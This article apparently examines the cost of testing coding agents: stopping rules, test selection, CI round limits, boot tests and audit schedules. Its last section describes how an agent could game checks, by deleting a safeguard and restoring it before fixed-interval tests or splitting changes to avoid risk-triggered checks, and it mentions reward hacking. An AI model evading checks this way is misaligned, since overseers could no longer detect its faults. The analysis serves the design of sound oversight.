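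Stopping mini-SWE-agent the first time tests passed saved 24 to 31 per cent of the cost but lowered the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. Under a more cautious rule, the agent stopped only after tests had passed twice on the same code. In 386 new runs, this saved 23 per cent of the cost and lowered the share solved by 1.0 point. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of at most two points, but the result was too uncertain to rule out a larger loss.

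How much a stopping rule loses depends on what the agent would have done next. Yang and colleagues express the change in the share of tasks solved as

−(share of runs stopped) × (share of those whose code would have changed) × (net repairs per change).

In both harnesses, each later change to the code produced an average of 0.07 to 0.08 net repairs. But SWE-agent would have changed the code in 40 per cent of the stopped runs and mini-SWE-agent in only 10 per cent. The cautious rule therefore lost about 3.2 solved tasks per 100 stopped runs in SWE-agent and 0.7 in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's later changes broke more than they repaired, so stopping it early slightly improved the results.

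The agent was poor at judging when to stop. When asked whether to submit after its first passing test, it agreed in 6 to 7 per cent of cases, although most of the code it kept working on already passed the hidden tests. Fine-tuning it to imitate the cautious rule cut the cost by 30 per cent and lost 1.2 points, but the result was again too uncertain to rule out a loss of more than two points.

An agent passing its own tests is also a weak reason to stop it. The hidden tests failed in about 30 per cent of the runs where a passing test triggered a stopping rule. A team that stops agents this way saves tokens but leaves its reviewers to find those faults.

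Rerunning tests on unchanged code is a small part of the waste. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents did this in 50 to 83 per cent of tasks, depending on the configuration, but the reruns accounted for at most 5.4 per cent of the cost of a task. Some reruns served a purpose, such as recovering output that the harness had cut off. Their share of the cost would be higher if each rerun were a 20-minute end-to-end test.

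### Test selection and limits in large projects

Continuous integration means running automated checks whenever somebody submits a change to a shared codebase. Large companies have far too many tests to run all of them each time. Stripe's *Minions* describes how the payments company handles this for its coding agents, which produce over a thousand merged pull requests a week. A local program first runs selected linters in under five seconds. The continuous-integration system then picks out the tests relevant to the change from more than three million and runs those.

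If those tests fail and no automatic fix exists, the agent gets one chance to repair the code and submit it again. After the second round, Stripe sends the work to the person who requested it. The company explains that each round uses tokens, computing and time, and that further rounds bring diminishing returns.

It gives no figures for those returns. If every repair had the same chance of success, a third round would be as worthwhile as a second. The limit makes more sense if the failures that remain after one repair are harder for the agent to fix, which is plausible. The limit also means that some changes need a person's attention because the team chose to save computing.

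An agent can get frequent feedback without running the full test suite if it runs only the tests that a change could affect. *PerfAgent* (2026), a system that makes existing programs faster, records which lines of code each test executes. When the agent edits a function, the harness runs only the tests that depend on that function. This cut the number of tests run by 66 to 99 per cent on one benchmark and 47 to 98 per cent on another, and the final code was correct more often than when the agent chose its own tests.

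This kind of test selection can catch only problems caused by changes that the recorded dependencies track. If the agent changes the stored discount codes from capitals to lower case, no line of the program changes, so the selection might leave out the test that would fail. Running all the tests occasionally catches such failures.

*TDAD* (2026) gives the agent a text file that lists, for each part of the code, the tests that a change might break. The agent can look up and run those tests before it submits a change, while the details of the change are still in its context.

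Random sampling is simpler because it needs no record of dependencies. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents at Anthropic that wrote a compiler able to build the Linux kernel. Left alone, the agents would spend hours running tests, so by default the harness offered a fast option that ran a random 1 or 10 per cent of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so an agent could recognise when its own change had broken something.

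If 16 agents each independently sample 10 per cent of the tests, together they run about 81 per cent of them. If each samples 1 per cent, together they run about 15 per cent. A fault outside an agent's own sample can reach the shared code before anyone notices. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones, and Carlini added continuous integration with stricter rules. The sampling may have contributed to these breakages, as may the program's growing size. They were still a problem when he later tried to improve the compiler.

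Some costly checks never enter continuous integration. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined the public test systems of a coding agent project with more than 300 tests. The tests checked that the software worked, but none measured how many tasks the agent solved or how many tokens it used. Some releases passed every check and still made the agent less effective or less efficient. The paper suggests that benchmark runs were probably too expensive to repeat for every change, but does not claim that their absence was the only cause. This is a real example of the proposed chain from cost to drift, although the role of cost is inferred rather than stated by the developers.

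A smaller benchmark could make that check affordable. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) picks tasks that represent different levels of difficulty and kinds of agent behaviour. Its subsets cut token costs by 90 per cent, and it recommends running them between periodic runs of the full benchmark.

### Making the whole-system check cheap enough to repeat

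Teams can also shorten a slow check by doing some of the work in advance. Stripe keeps a pool of machines with the code already copied and the type checker's results stored, so an agent can start within ten seconds. A background program runs linters on each change before anyone asks for the results, so developers can get most fixes in under a second.

Carlini made a check more informative. Sixteen agents were writing a compiler, and when it failed to build a working Linux kernel, they all hit the same fault and overwrote one another's repairs. His new harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in those randomly chosen files. Repeating this with different files let the agents locate different faults at the same time.

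*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) gives the clearest account of what a whole-system check can add. One Claude agent wrote a small operating system and the assembler, compiler and linker that build it. The human operator set goals and answered questions but wrote no code. The agent also wrote its own checks. These included 16 small programs that tested the compiler in seconds, and a test that booted the whole system in an emulator, typed commands and compared the output with the expected text.

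| Check | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Small compiler tests | 64 | 8 |
| Boot test of the whole system | 51 | 15 |

Analysis of the complete session record found 113 defects in the system, 45 of which produced no error message. Checks that booted the machine or compared successive versions of the compiler first revealed 18 of the 113.

One fault was in an assembler instruction for storing large numbers. None of the small tests used it, but the boot loader did, so the machine never started. In another case, the compiler confused the backspace character with the letter *b*, so a typed "build" appeared on the screen as "uild". Component tests cover the cases their author thought of, and the agent that wrote these tests had also made the mistakes.

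The agent could routinely boot the machine as a check because it had made the boot test easy to run and read. From the beginning, the system sent all its output, including crash reports, to a text file, and the test ended with a clear pass or fail. When the boot test exposed a defect, the agent added a small test that could catch later defects of the same kind in seconds.

The checks themselves had 12 defects. For example, some improvised commands printed a success message after an earlier step had failed. The study covers one session with one model and a system of about 12,000 lines, including its build tools, so it can't show how often boot tests find faults that other tests miss. A comparable test of a large commercial system would also take much longer.

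### Fixed, random and risk-triggered schedules

When a check stays too expensive to run on every change, a team has to decide which changes to test. A fixed schedule might test every tenth change, a random one might test each change with 10% probability, and a risk-triggered one might test the 10% of changes that look riskiest.

The fixed schedule finds a fault that stays in the code sooner, on average. If the fault is equally likely to arrive at any point in the cycle, the agent makes an average of 4.5 further changes before the test finds it. Under the random schedule the average is nine, and there is a 12 per cent chance that the agent makes 20 changes in a row without a test.

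The random schedule is better when problems follow the timing of the checks. Suppose an agent deletes a safeguard in some changes but restores it before every tenth one. The fixed schedule never catches this, while the random one has a 10 per cent chance of catching each deletion and so a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one in ten.

If the risk estimate is good, a risk-triggered schedule can find far more faults than random checking with the same number of checks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and 30 of those are among the 100 that look riskiest. Checking those 100 finds 30 faults, while checking 100 at random finds about five. But the other 20 faulty changes never get a costly check, so the team gets no information about how many there are.

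If the faults are spread evenly among the risky changes, moving 20 of the 100 checks to randomly chosen changes would lower the number of faults found to about 25. The random checks would let the team estimate how many faults the risk score misses. Twenty checks would find less than one such fault on average, so the estimate would become useful only after many thousands of changes.

An agent can adapt to a schedule only if it can learn what the schedule is, for example from its instructions, files in the repository, or training. A fixed interval is the easiest to anticipate. A risk trigger is also predictable if it depends on things the agent can see, such as which files a change touches or how many lines it adds. An agent penalized in training for failing costly checks could learn to split one large change into several small ones that never trigger a check. With a random schedule, an agent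 that knows the rate still can't tell which changes the team will test. However, the earlier training experiments showed that random audits may fail to discourage hacking when they are too rare.

None of these studies tested whether agents learn to avoid scheduled checks, but Yang and colleagues showed through fine-tuning that a model can learn a simple trigger from little data. After training on 215 examples of stopping and 896 of continuing, Qwen3.6-27B departed from the "passed twice" rule in at most 2.2 per cent of recorded test runs. The researchers deliberately taught it the rule, whereas an agent in ordinary training would have to discover a trigger from its rewards.
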